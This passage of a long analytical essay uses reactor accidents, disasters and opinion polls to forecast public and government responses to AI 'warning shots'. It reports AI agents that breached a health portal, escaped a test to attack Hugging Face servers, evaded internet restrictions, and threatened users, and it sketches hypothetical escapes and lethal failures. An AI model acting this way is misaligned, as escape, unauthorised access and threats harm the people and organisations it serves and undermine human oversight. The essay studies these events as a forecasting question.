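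A third team, Makarin, Qian and Wang, counted the reactors operating in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), they found that growth in the number of reactors slowed abruptly after Chernobyl, by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on the model. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it slowed by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year, and in the others by 0.3 at most. In the United States, the number of reactors kept climbing steeply after Three Mile Island and stopped only after Chernobyl.

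Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on this research, concludes that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States, but that doesn't follow. By 1973, utilities had already ordered the American reactors that opened in the 1980s, and the number of reactors levelled off when builders had finished them. Judged by that number, any event in the late 1980s would seem to have ended construction.

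| What researchers counted | After Three Mile Island | After Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| New orders, United States | Had already stopped in 1978 | None left to stop |
| Capacity on which building began, 31 countries | No worldwide change, but a collapse in the United States | Fell |
| Whether a country built reactors, 129 countries | Less likely | Less likely |
| Reactors in operation, United States | Kept rising | Stopped rising |

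Reactor orders change soonest after an event, and the number of reactors in operation changes last, often a decade later. To learn whether an accident changed companies' decisions, a forecaster should look at orders, or for AI perhaps at planned investment in data centres.

Makarin and colleagues think democracies slowed down most because companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels used the public's fear to fight a competitor. They examined about 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power, especially on close votes and on the bills that mattered most to the industry. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy but no more likely to speak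 about other questions of public safety, which suggests that safety wasn't their main concern. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the research, adds that growth slowed most in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves.

The donations are weaker evidence than the speeches, because companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. And lobbying after 1986 can't explain why American utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978. But if the researchers are broadly right, the accident mattered because it helped people who already wanted to stop nuclear power. An AI accident would work the same way only if AI had opponents with comparable money and motives.

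### The same accident in different countries

Sweden took a bigger political step after the minor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania than after the severe one at Chernobyl, which was much closer. After Three Mile Island, its government called a referendum on nuclear power, and the country decided to phase it out by 2010. According to research that Csereklyei reviews, there would have been no referendum without the accident, but the political parties acted mainly to protect their own short-term interests. The government then allowed new plants to load fuel and others to be built. In 1986, Chernobyl dropped heavy fallout on Sweden and public pressure was immense, but the government did not speed up the phase-out.

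After Chernobyl, the share of people in Finland with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%. Finland stopped building reactors, but by 2005 it had decided to build a new one. The 2022 forum post counts Finland as a success for anti-nuclear campaigners, which it was for about two decades. Csereklyei's statistical analysis attributes the Finnish pause to Three Mile Island instead of Chernobyl. However, her estimated effect of Three Mile Island lasts until 2004, which covers nearly all the years Chernobyl could have affected, so the model can hardly separate the two effects.

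Reactor construction starts in Germany fell after both accidents. In 2000 the government decided to phase out nuclear power, but a later government let existing reactors run longer. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 led Germany to reverse its policy again. It immediately disconnected about 8 gigawatts of capacity and passed a law to close the remaining plants by 2022. Csereklyei says it is debatable how much approaching elections explain the decision.

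France went on building reactors after Three Mile Island. Its construction starts fell after Chernobyl, but this may have been because it already had enough reactors. By the mid-1980s, nuclear plants supplied 65% to 70% of French electricity, and operators sometimes ran them below capacity because there was a surplus. Csereklyei also found no relationship between how long construction slowed in each country and how far its capital was from Chernobyl.

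The responses to Fukushima were just as uneven. Japan shut down all its reactors and later reopened some. The United States and China made few immediate changes, and American builders went ahead with two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first new ones since Three Mile Island. In Gallup polls cited by Makarin and colleagues, American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but much besides the accident could have affected opinion over those six years. Chernobyl led to two binding treaties within five months, whereas Fukushima, which has the same top severity rating, led to a non-binding action plan, according to a study of international agreements by The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI.

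According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, 420 reactors operated worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019. This stagnation is a far milder outcome than the fate of the airship, and it may be ending. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, reports a renewed turn to nuclear power, so the war has apparently helped to undo some of the accidents' effects.

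### Disasters outside the nuclear industry

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, outrage over the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up oil spills. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island produced less concrete results. Birkland argues that this was because people couldn't see its effects and the two sides of the nuclear debate were already far apart.

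This complicates the advice to start the public argument before an AI accident happens. A long argument may give people a way to interpret the accident, but it also gives the other side time to organise. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate, and that interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. AI companies and their critics already appear to be planning for this.

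Birkland studied events that people noticed. A larger study of natural disasters, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found no association between countries' exposure to disasters and changes in their policies. The researchers used a database of 10,976 events since 1970 to compare the number and severity of disasters in each of 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with that country's long-term average. They then checked whether its policies for reducing disaster risk improved over the following four years, using progress scores that governments gave themselves on 22 goals.

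Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters improved no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less. This was true whether the researchers measured severity by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan both suffered losses several times their usual level, yet Chile reported the second-largest improvement and Japan reported none.

The scores are subjective, and governments may rate themselves too generously. Japan's result also shows that the size of the reaction depends heavily on which policy is examined. By this measure, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami left Japan's general disaster policy unchanged, but they also caused the Fukushima accident, after which Japan shut down every reactor. The same event could therefore be coded as "no change" or "drastic change", depending on the source.

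The study also found that 63 of the 85 countries (74%) reported better policies in the second period, but countries with milder disasters improved at least as much as those with worse ones. A forecaster who looked only at what followed a few disasters would find improvement about three times out of four, and might conclude that disasters usually lead to reform. Besides the base rate, we need to know how often the outcome happens without the event.

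The same problem arises with gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 US states over 25 years. That is about 2.6 new laws per state per year, so the average state will almost certainly pass a gun law in any two-year period, with or without a mass shooting.

To isolate the effect of mass shootings, the researchers compared changes in states that had just had one with changes in other states. They counted incidents with at least four deaths and excluded gang crime and most family killings, which left 169 shootings. The timing of mass shootings is close to random, so the comparison is about as good as any in research on public reactions. Legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state.

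The effect of mass shootings on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the state legislature. Where Republicans did, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. The researchers found no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in control, except after shootings that killed ten or more people. Both parties tightened the law after those, but that result rests on only 11 cases.

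The people who classified the laws disagreed about 48% of them, and the comparison between states can't detect a nationwide response. Still, the finding is strong evidence against assuming that an alarming event leads to stricter rules. Republican legislators treated shootings as a reason to arm teachers. Politicians who believe that the best protection against hostile AI is more AI could respond similarly to an accident, by loosening the rules on developers who work on defence.

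Both large studies also bear on the 2022 forum author's claim, made with 90% confidence, that the size of an accident matters less than how people discuss it. The natural disaster results fit the claim, since severity made no difference to policy. The mass shooting results fit it only in part. Mass shootings cause about 0.13% of American gun deaths, yet by a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. But among mass shootings, each additional death brought 2.3% more bills, and the deadlier ones got far more television coverage. A forecaster might conclude that an accident's size affects how much attention it gets, but only if it is the kind of event people pay attention to.

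### Why some events lead to laws

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation for this variation. As The Option Space summarises it, a major policy change needs three things at once: an undeniable problem, a workable solution that experts have already developed, and favourable politics. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly, but someone still has to push a proposal through it. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

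The scheme fits many of the cases. Congress had argued about oil spills for 14 years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so proposals were ready. Scientists had warned since 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. When researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations and DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. After mass shootings, Republican legislators had a proposal they liked and the votes to pass it.

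An accident supplies only the first of Kingdon's three conditions, a recognized problem. Suppose that after a serious AI accident there is a 60% chance that a workable proposal is ready and a 60% chance that politics favour it. If the two are independent, the window opens only 36% of the time, even though everybody agrees there is a problem. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a forecaster can be confident about public opinion and doubtful about legislation.

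Kingdon's account is better at explaining the past than at predicting. After an event that led to nothing, one can always say that the politics were unfavourable. To test the account, a researcher would have to record before each event whether a solution was ready and whether politics favoured it, and then see how often a law followed. We can at least make that record for AI now, by asking which bills already have sponsors and who would block them.

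### Lists of warning shots

People who work on AI governance have made their own collections of past cases. The most convenient collection is AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), which has 12 entries from six industries. By a generous count, ten of the 12 contributed to some new policy. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose influence on climate policy is unclear, and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory.

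That 83% can't serve as a base rate, because an event almost had to lead to a lasting policy to be on the list. The entries also overlap. Two American scandals over medical experiments, at Willowbrook and Tuskegee, led to the same 1974 law. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep both contributed to Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops.

Neither event in that last pair involved a genetically modified crop, and AI Impacts rates both as low in relevance. Yet opposition to such crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The public may therefore turn against AI because of a scandal in another technology, which a forecaster who watches only AI accidents would miss.

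The Option Space chose its cases more carefully. It looked for events that were well documented, that people in AI governance often mention, and that differed in how much international cooperation followed. One failure it discusses is the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which led to no binding agreement. The study concludes that a treaty is more likely when five conditions hold:

- a trusted institution already exists
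- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' interests align
- a solution is available

The study has four main cases, too few to test five conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and many different explanations would fit four cases equally well. The study offers the conditions only as a rough guide. Its account of the nuclear industry is more useful. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but after Chernobyl, operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on INPO, the inspection body the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island. A count of what happened within two years of the first accident would miss this. The two accidents are also not fully independent cases, because the response to the second built on the response to the first.

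Most of the cases that people cite in forecasts about AI became examples because of what followed them. These include the Exxon Valdez, the ozone hole, the Tuskegee study and, in the 2022 forecast, Three Mile Island. Makarin, Qian and Wang also picked Chernobyl to explain a slump they already knew about. The natural disasters, the mass shootings and Csereklyei's three reactor accidents are better sources for base rates because they entered their datasets by meeting a threshold for harm or severity.

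### Counting the cases

A fair count requires choosing events without regard to what happened afterward. The table below covers eight reactor accidents since 1960, each included because people died in the plant, fuel melted, or the reactor lost cooling water or major safety systems. The entries describe the response in the country where the accident happened.

| Accident | Shift in opinion | New law within two years | Lasting change in the industry |
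|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1, United States, 1961 | No | No | No |
| Fermi 1, United States, 1966 | No | No | No |
| Lucens, Switzerland, 1969 | No | No | No |
| Browns Ferry, United States, 1975 | No | No | Yes, fire-safety rules |
| Davis-Besse, United States, 1977 | No | No | No |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Yes | Minor | Yes, industry inspections and new rules |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Yes | Yes, two treaties | Yes, little new building for 20 years |
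| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Yes | Yes, a new regulator | Yes, long shutdowns |

Several of these entries are debatable. For the first five accidents, "No" under opinion mostly means no evidence of a shift, because pollsters weren't asking the right questions at the right times. Engineers changed how they designed control rods after SL-1, and counting that as a lasting change would raise the total in the last column from four out of eight to five. If reactions abroad counted too, Sweden's referendum would strengthen the case for a "Yes" under new law for Three Mile Island.

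The list also leaves out some little-known accidents, mostly outside the United States. Those accidents probably drew little reaction, so the true rates are likely to be lower than the ones in the table. And Davis-Besse is well known today mainly because the same fault later led to Three Mile Island, so the selection of accidents is not fully independent of what happened afterward.

With those reservations, we can calculate base rates for three reference classes that a reasonable person might choose. We count only major laws, so Three Mile Island scores zero for legislation.

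| Reference class | Shift in opinion | Major new law | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight accidents | 3 of 8 (38%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Severity of 5 or higher | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| American accidents | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The chance of a shift in opinion is 20% or 75%, depending on the reference class. Such small samples need smoothing, and the rule of succession narrows the range to 29% to 67%. For a major new law, the range is 14% to 50%. The choice of class still more than doubles the forecast, and we can't tell from the data which class is right.

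Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, argued in 2007 that a version of it affects all the main accounts of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. In his view, we should treat probabilities as conditional from the start. The chance of a strong reaction given an American reactor accident can then differ from the chance given a severe reactor accident, and both can be correct. But a forecaster who wants a single number for one particular event, such as the next AI accident, still has to decide which of its features to condition on.

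Severity seems the better guide to public opinion. A warning shot is by definition visible and serious, so a fault the public barely noticed, like the one at Davis-Besse, wouldn't count. This favours the severity class, where the rate is 75%, or 67% after smoothing. For legislation the country probably matters more, because Congress, its parties and its lobbyists will decide what passes. This favours the American class, where the smoothed rate is 14%. But four of the five American accidents were too small or too obscure to put much pressure on Congress, so 14% may be too low for a disaster everybody has seen.

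The standard advice is to use the narrowest reference class that still has enough cases for reliable statistics. A forecaster who wants to know how Americans would react to a severe accident should therefore look for severe American accidents. Three Mile Island is the only one in the table.

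## How the public and governments have reacted to AI incidents

Forecasters in 2022 had no serious AI accidents to learn from, so they borrowed reactor accidents. They now have a short record of AI incidents, with polls from before and after them. None of the incidents has caused mass harm, so the record mostly covers reactions to warnings and near misses. The main events are:

- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced most people to modern AI.
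- **June 2026:** An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September.
- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had escaped a test and attacked the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.
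- **20 September 2026:** Another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most happened in May or June, but the public learned of them between July and October. Polls and policies from June or earlier therefore serve as a baseline.

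The incidents are also less independent than they look. Freedom Bunker, a site that opposes new AI rules, traces the Hugging Face breach and others involving Anthropic, Meta and Google models to tests run with a single contractor. The contractor notified all four companies in late July, and they went public one at a time over seven weeks. A forecaster who treated each company's disclosure as a separate observation would count one mistake several times.

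### Worry jumped in 2023, attention in 2026

The clearest jump in worry about AI followed a product launch. Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

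That 14-point rise is slightly larger than the best estimates of the fall in support for reactors after Three Mile Island. But the latest Pew survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, before the disclosures began, so it does not measure their effect.

The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited has been flat since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

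A second yearly series showed a different pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but someone who compared only the last two figures would find an eight-point rise and might attribute it to the incidents.

Fear for jobs has followed a steadier upward trend. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), months before the Hugging Face breach became known. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A forecaster who ignored this trend would blame the incidents for changes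 that would have happened without them.

Worry about AI was widespread before July. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reported a May poll in which 77% of voters said government action on AI was extremely or very urgent. But few people treated AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 voters at the start of June, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues.

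Attention therefore had more room to grow than worry did. Four poll questions repeated in 2026 fit this pattern. Two are from Reuters/Ipsos polls, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The other two are from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

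| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (CNA) | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | About 0 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 points |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | +6 points |
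| AI is a top-five priority for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 11% (August 2026) | 21% (October 2026) | +10 points |

The most informative result is in the first row, where the share of voters who thought AI could threaten humanity's future barely changed between the two polls. In that time, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and a researcher from a leading laboratory said the technology might kill everyone. The earlier poll had 4,446 respondents and a margin of error of about two points, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

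The three-point rise in the second row could easily be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points for that poll alone and about four for the difference between two polls of that size. The six-point rise in support for regulation is probably real, but it happened over ten months and looks more like a trend than a jump.

Public attention to AI jumped after August 2026. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 7% to 11% between December 2025 and August 2026, about half a point a month, and then rose by five points a month over the next two months. The polls sampled about 1,000 people each, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three points between two of them. AI still remained far behind inflation, which 61% chose.

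It's hard to tell from the polls what caused the jump, because Coxon's post, the last of the disclosures and the industry's own calls for a slowdown all came within a few weeks. Candidates were also campaigning for the midterm elections on 3 November, in which AI had become a significant issue.

### Polls that look like before and after but aren't

Pollsters often asked about AI in September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly. The 71% from May came from a different firm's poll, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that worry fell while the disclosures were coming out. AP-NORC has no earlier result on this question to compare with.

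It is also easy to mistake a difference in question wording for a change in public opinion. Jain reports that 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The two results are less than four months apart. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so most of the 46-point gap is probably due to wording.

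A better clue comes from a survey by the research firm Public First, which polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from 13 to 15 September, a week after Coxon's post. In the United States, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports 45% to 51% support for a pause across the six countries. The argument over Coxon's warning was loudest in Washington, yet Americans were no keener on a pause than Germans, Canadians or Spaniards. Either the news had the same effect everywhere within a week, or most people already held these views.

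CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that very few Americans wanted AI stopped completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, but they also wanted to slow down. Those wishes are hard to reconcile, and politicians can respond to whichever one they prefer.

The largest shift in American opinion on AI was about data centres and had nothing to do with an accident. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* reports a Heatmap poll in which opposition to building an AI data centre nearby rose from 42% to 75% in a year, a bigger change than any that polls recorded after Three Mile Island. People complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution and secret deals with local officials. Anger about AI may focus on data centres whatever its cause, because they have neighbours and a misbehaving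 AI system usually does not.

### What governments did

The US government's strongest action against an AI company in 2026 came before the public knew about any of the agent incidents. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. A June executive order also set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

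These measures came before the Hugging Face breach, so they were not a response to it. They show that governments can restrain AI companies without waiting for an accident to frighten voters.

The federal response to Coxon's warning was weaker. In the Irish Times's account of the days that followed, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of President Trump, attacked the AI companies at the same conference, and members of Congress expressed alarm. The speaker of the House then sent its members home a day early for the election campaign. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and his attorney general called the debate an attempt to influence the midterms.

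More followed over the next three months, mostly from bodies using powers they already had:

| Response | Date (2026) | Under way before the disclosures? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress | From 23 July | Probably in part | None is law |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Began in summer, confirmed in October | Unclear, but its powers are much older | Continuing |
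| California governor's order on oversight | 18 September | No, though the state already had an AI policy effort | Asks for recommendations |
| Voluntary principles agreed by six AI companies | Around 1 October | No | No penalty for breaking them |
| European Commission inquiries | By mid-October | The law was, the inquiries weren't | Formal investigations planned |
| Australian plans for tougher rules | Autumn | Unclear | Still plans in November |

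Two of the bills date from 23 July, when the disclosures had only just begun. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown under specified conditions. The FRONTIER Act covers risk management, audits and incident reports. Both bills had a sponsor from each party. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) lists a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, one of which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

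It would be too early to count this as a case where no law followed. Congress took about 15 months to pass even a minor statute after Three Mile Island, and only five months had passed since the first disclosures. Proposals were ready, but a policy window also needs favourable politics, and the president opposed new limits while the House was away until after the election.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) moved faster because it didn't need a new law. It used its existing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, among other things. The FTC later demanded testimony from executives. This is some evidence against the view that the response to an AI accident will be weak because AI has no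 regulator like the one for nuclear power. An agency with general powers can investigate, though it can't inspect every laboratory or write detailed safety rules as easily as a dedicated regulator could.

Europe had its law in place before the incidents, which gave officials a reason to use it. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. By 4 December, Reuters was relaying a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Some lawyers doubt that the law applies, because it exempts research.

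Australia is the best example of a government reacting to a single incident on its own territory. The prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) links the plans for tougher rules to the breach. The direct harm alone would have given officials little reason to act.

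### What the companies did

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down enough for people to keep control. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, agreed. On 25 September OpenAI said it had paused some training and testing of its most capable models while it checked its fixes.

In October Anthropic also gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with four outside organisations, including METR, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

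This outside inspection is the closest thing so far to the nuclear industry's INPO, but each AI company chose its own inspectors and set its own terms, whereas INPO held every plant to one set of standards. Both companies had worked with outside evaluators before 2026, so the incidents probably sped up an existing practice. Whether the change lasts depends on what happens when an evaluator wants to publish damaging findings.

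### Scoring the five claims of 2022

The 2022 post assigns a 95% probability to the claim that warning shots can influence the public quickly and strongly. The record supports this claim for public attention, since the share of people who made AI a priority nearly doubled in two months. The claim remains untested for opposition to AI. Worry hardly changed in the repeated polls, and the big jump in 2023 followed a successful product rather than an accident.

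The second claim, at 90%, was that an accident's size matters less than earlier discussion, media coverage and attitudes to whoever was responsible. This has weak support. Coxon's post harmed nobody, yet it drew a far bigger political reaction in the United States than the breach of a foreign health portal. But every event on the list was small, so a proper test would need at least one large accident, preferably of a kind that people hadn't already been arguing about for years.

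The claim about confusion, which got 50%, has two parts. The first is that confusion about the technology would stop people from seeing the threat beforehand. The evidence goes against this, since large majorities were already worried in May. The second part, that confusion makes people more afraid once they do see the threat, is untested. Navigator Research found that 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26% of frequent users. That could mean that unfamiliarity causes fear, or that frightened people avoid AI. Gallup found that people's confidence in their own knowledge of AI rose from 64% to 70% over two years, and that the belief that AI does more harm than good rose in the second year.

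The claim about coalitions, at 85%, is also untested. Sanders and Bannon make an unusually broad alliance, and several bills have backers in both parties, but neither the broad efforts nor the narrow ones have produced a federal law. The coalition also seems to be getting harder to hold together, with a political divide similar to the one nuclear power's opponents faced. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

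Opposition to data centres may offer a better test of that claim. Opponents outnumber supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 75 among Democrats, so local campaigners have the broad support that the 2022 author recommended. If these campaigners win more often than those who oppose AI itself, the claim will look stronger, although winning a local planning dispute is much easier than passing a national law.

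The last claim, made with 80% confidence, was that legislation would probably be ineffective by default and that the industry might do better by regulating itself. This is also untested, because Congress has passed no legislation to judge. The companies did act sooner than Congress, but that doesn't show their measures were effective, and the voluntary principles have no penalties.

These scores are all weak evidence for a forecaster, because the author's probabilities were about warning shots in general, while the 2026 events overlapped and came in the middle of an election campaign. The most useful result is probably the contrast between attention and belief, because a forecaster relying on Three Mile Island would have expected both to change.

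### Would a real disaster work differently?

Many people inside AI companies think the mild reactions of 2026 tell us little about how the public would react to a major attack. In the Axios scenarios, which Freedom Bunker repeats, they expect a public revolt after banking, power or water fails, either because agents escape from a company's test environment or because somebody finds a destructive use for a model already on sale. The planners think a shutdown would be difficult because the economy depends on AI spending, nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, and many security specialists think that defending against rogue AI will take more AI. OpenAI told Axios that it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable.

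The insiders' forecast is plausible as far as public opinion goes, because a week without power is far easier to grasp than a breach at a company most people have never heard of. The Irish Times similarly argues that in 2026 agents running loose online were too abstract a danger to alarm people worried about food and fuel prices. But the insiders are extrapolating well beyond anything in the record, and they have reasons to prepare for the worst case whether or not it is likely.

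Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that even a deadly accident would reliably help her cause. In her hypothetical case, a misaligned AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. Lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another story or lost interest, and the next such event worries them less. She thinks a disaster warns people only if they already understand the danger, so campaigners should do the slow work of persuading them now.

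The events of 2026 partly support her view, because people fitted the news to what they already believed. Some sceptics suspected that the companies' accidents weren't accidents, and others called Coxon's resignation a publicity stunt because he had worked with a marketing agency. But confusion about causes can make AI seem more dangerous as well as less. She imagines one AI failure that looks like several unrelated faults, whereas in 2026 one contractor's mistake looked like a wave of AI breakouts.

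Her example of a warning that worked was ChatGPT. Seeing it hold a conversation immediately gave her a sense of what was coming, and the Pew series suggests that many others felt something similar. That fits her argument about clarity better than her argument about preparation, since most people had thought little about AI risk when ChatGPT appeared.

People often reply to Elmore that some moments are better than others for persuading people, and that campaigners should keep staff and proposals in reserve for them. She accepts this as long as someone does the groundwork first. Others think accidents matter mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as investigators do after a plane crash. If so, a small accident could make AI safer even if the public ignored it.

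The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a deeper objection, that calling an incident a warning shot is already an interpretation of it. He was responding to an episode in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened its users. People who already feared AI saw a warning, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and the episode soon became a joke. Almost by definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can point that out. People who say they will take the risk seriously after a warning shot have not said what would convince them.

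If forecasters or campaigners count an event as a warning shot only when the public treats it as one, the base rate of public reaction will be 100% by definition, because the events were selected on the outcome. They can avoid this by fixing the criteria in advance, for example "an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission", and then counting every event that meets them, including the ones nobody remembers. By that criterion, the Medicare breach counts as a warning shot even in the United States, where it probably had little effect on opinion.

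A more hopeful argument is that a convincing scare should overcome leaders' usual inertia because their own lives are at stake. A president can expect to survive a pandemic or a flood, but not an AI that kills everyone. The reaction to Coxon doesn't test this argument well, because Trump and his vice-president evidently weren't convinced. The behavior of the people who run the AI companies is better evidence. According to Coxon, those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Several of them now want to slow down, but they kept building for years despite that belief, largely because each expected the others to carry on. Leaders who fear for their own lives may likewise want an agreement but still be unwilling to stop first.

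## Which ways of using analogies forecast better

People who forecast from past events may cite the first case that comes to mind or follow a written procedure. Researchers have tested several of these approaches against what later happened.

### How a past event can steer a decision

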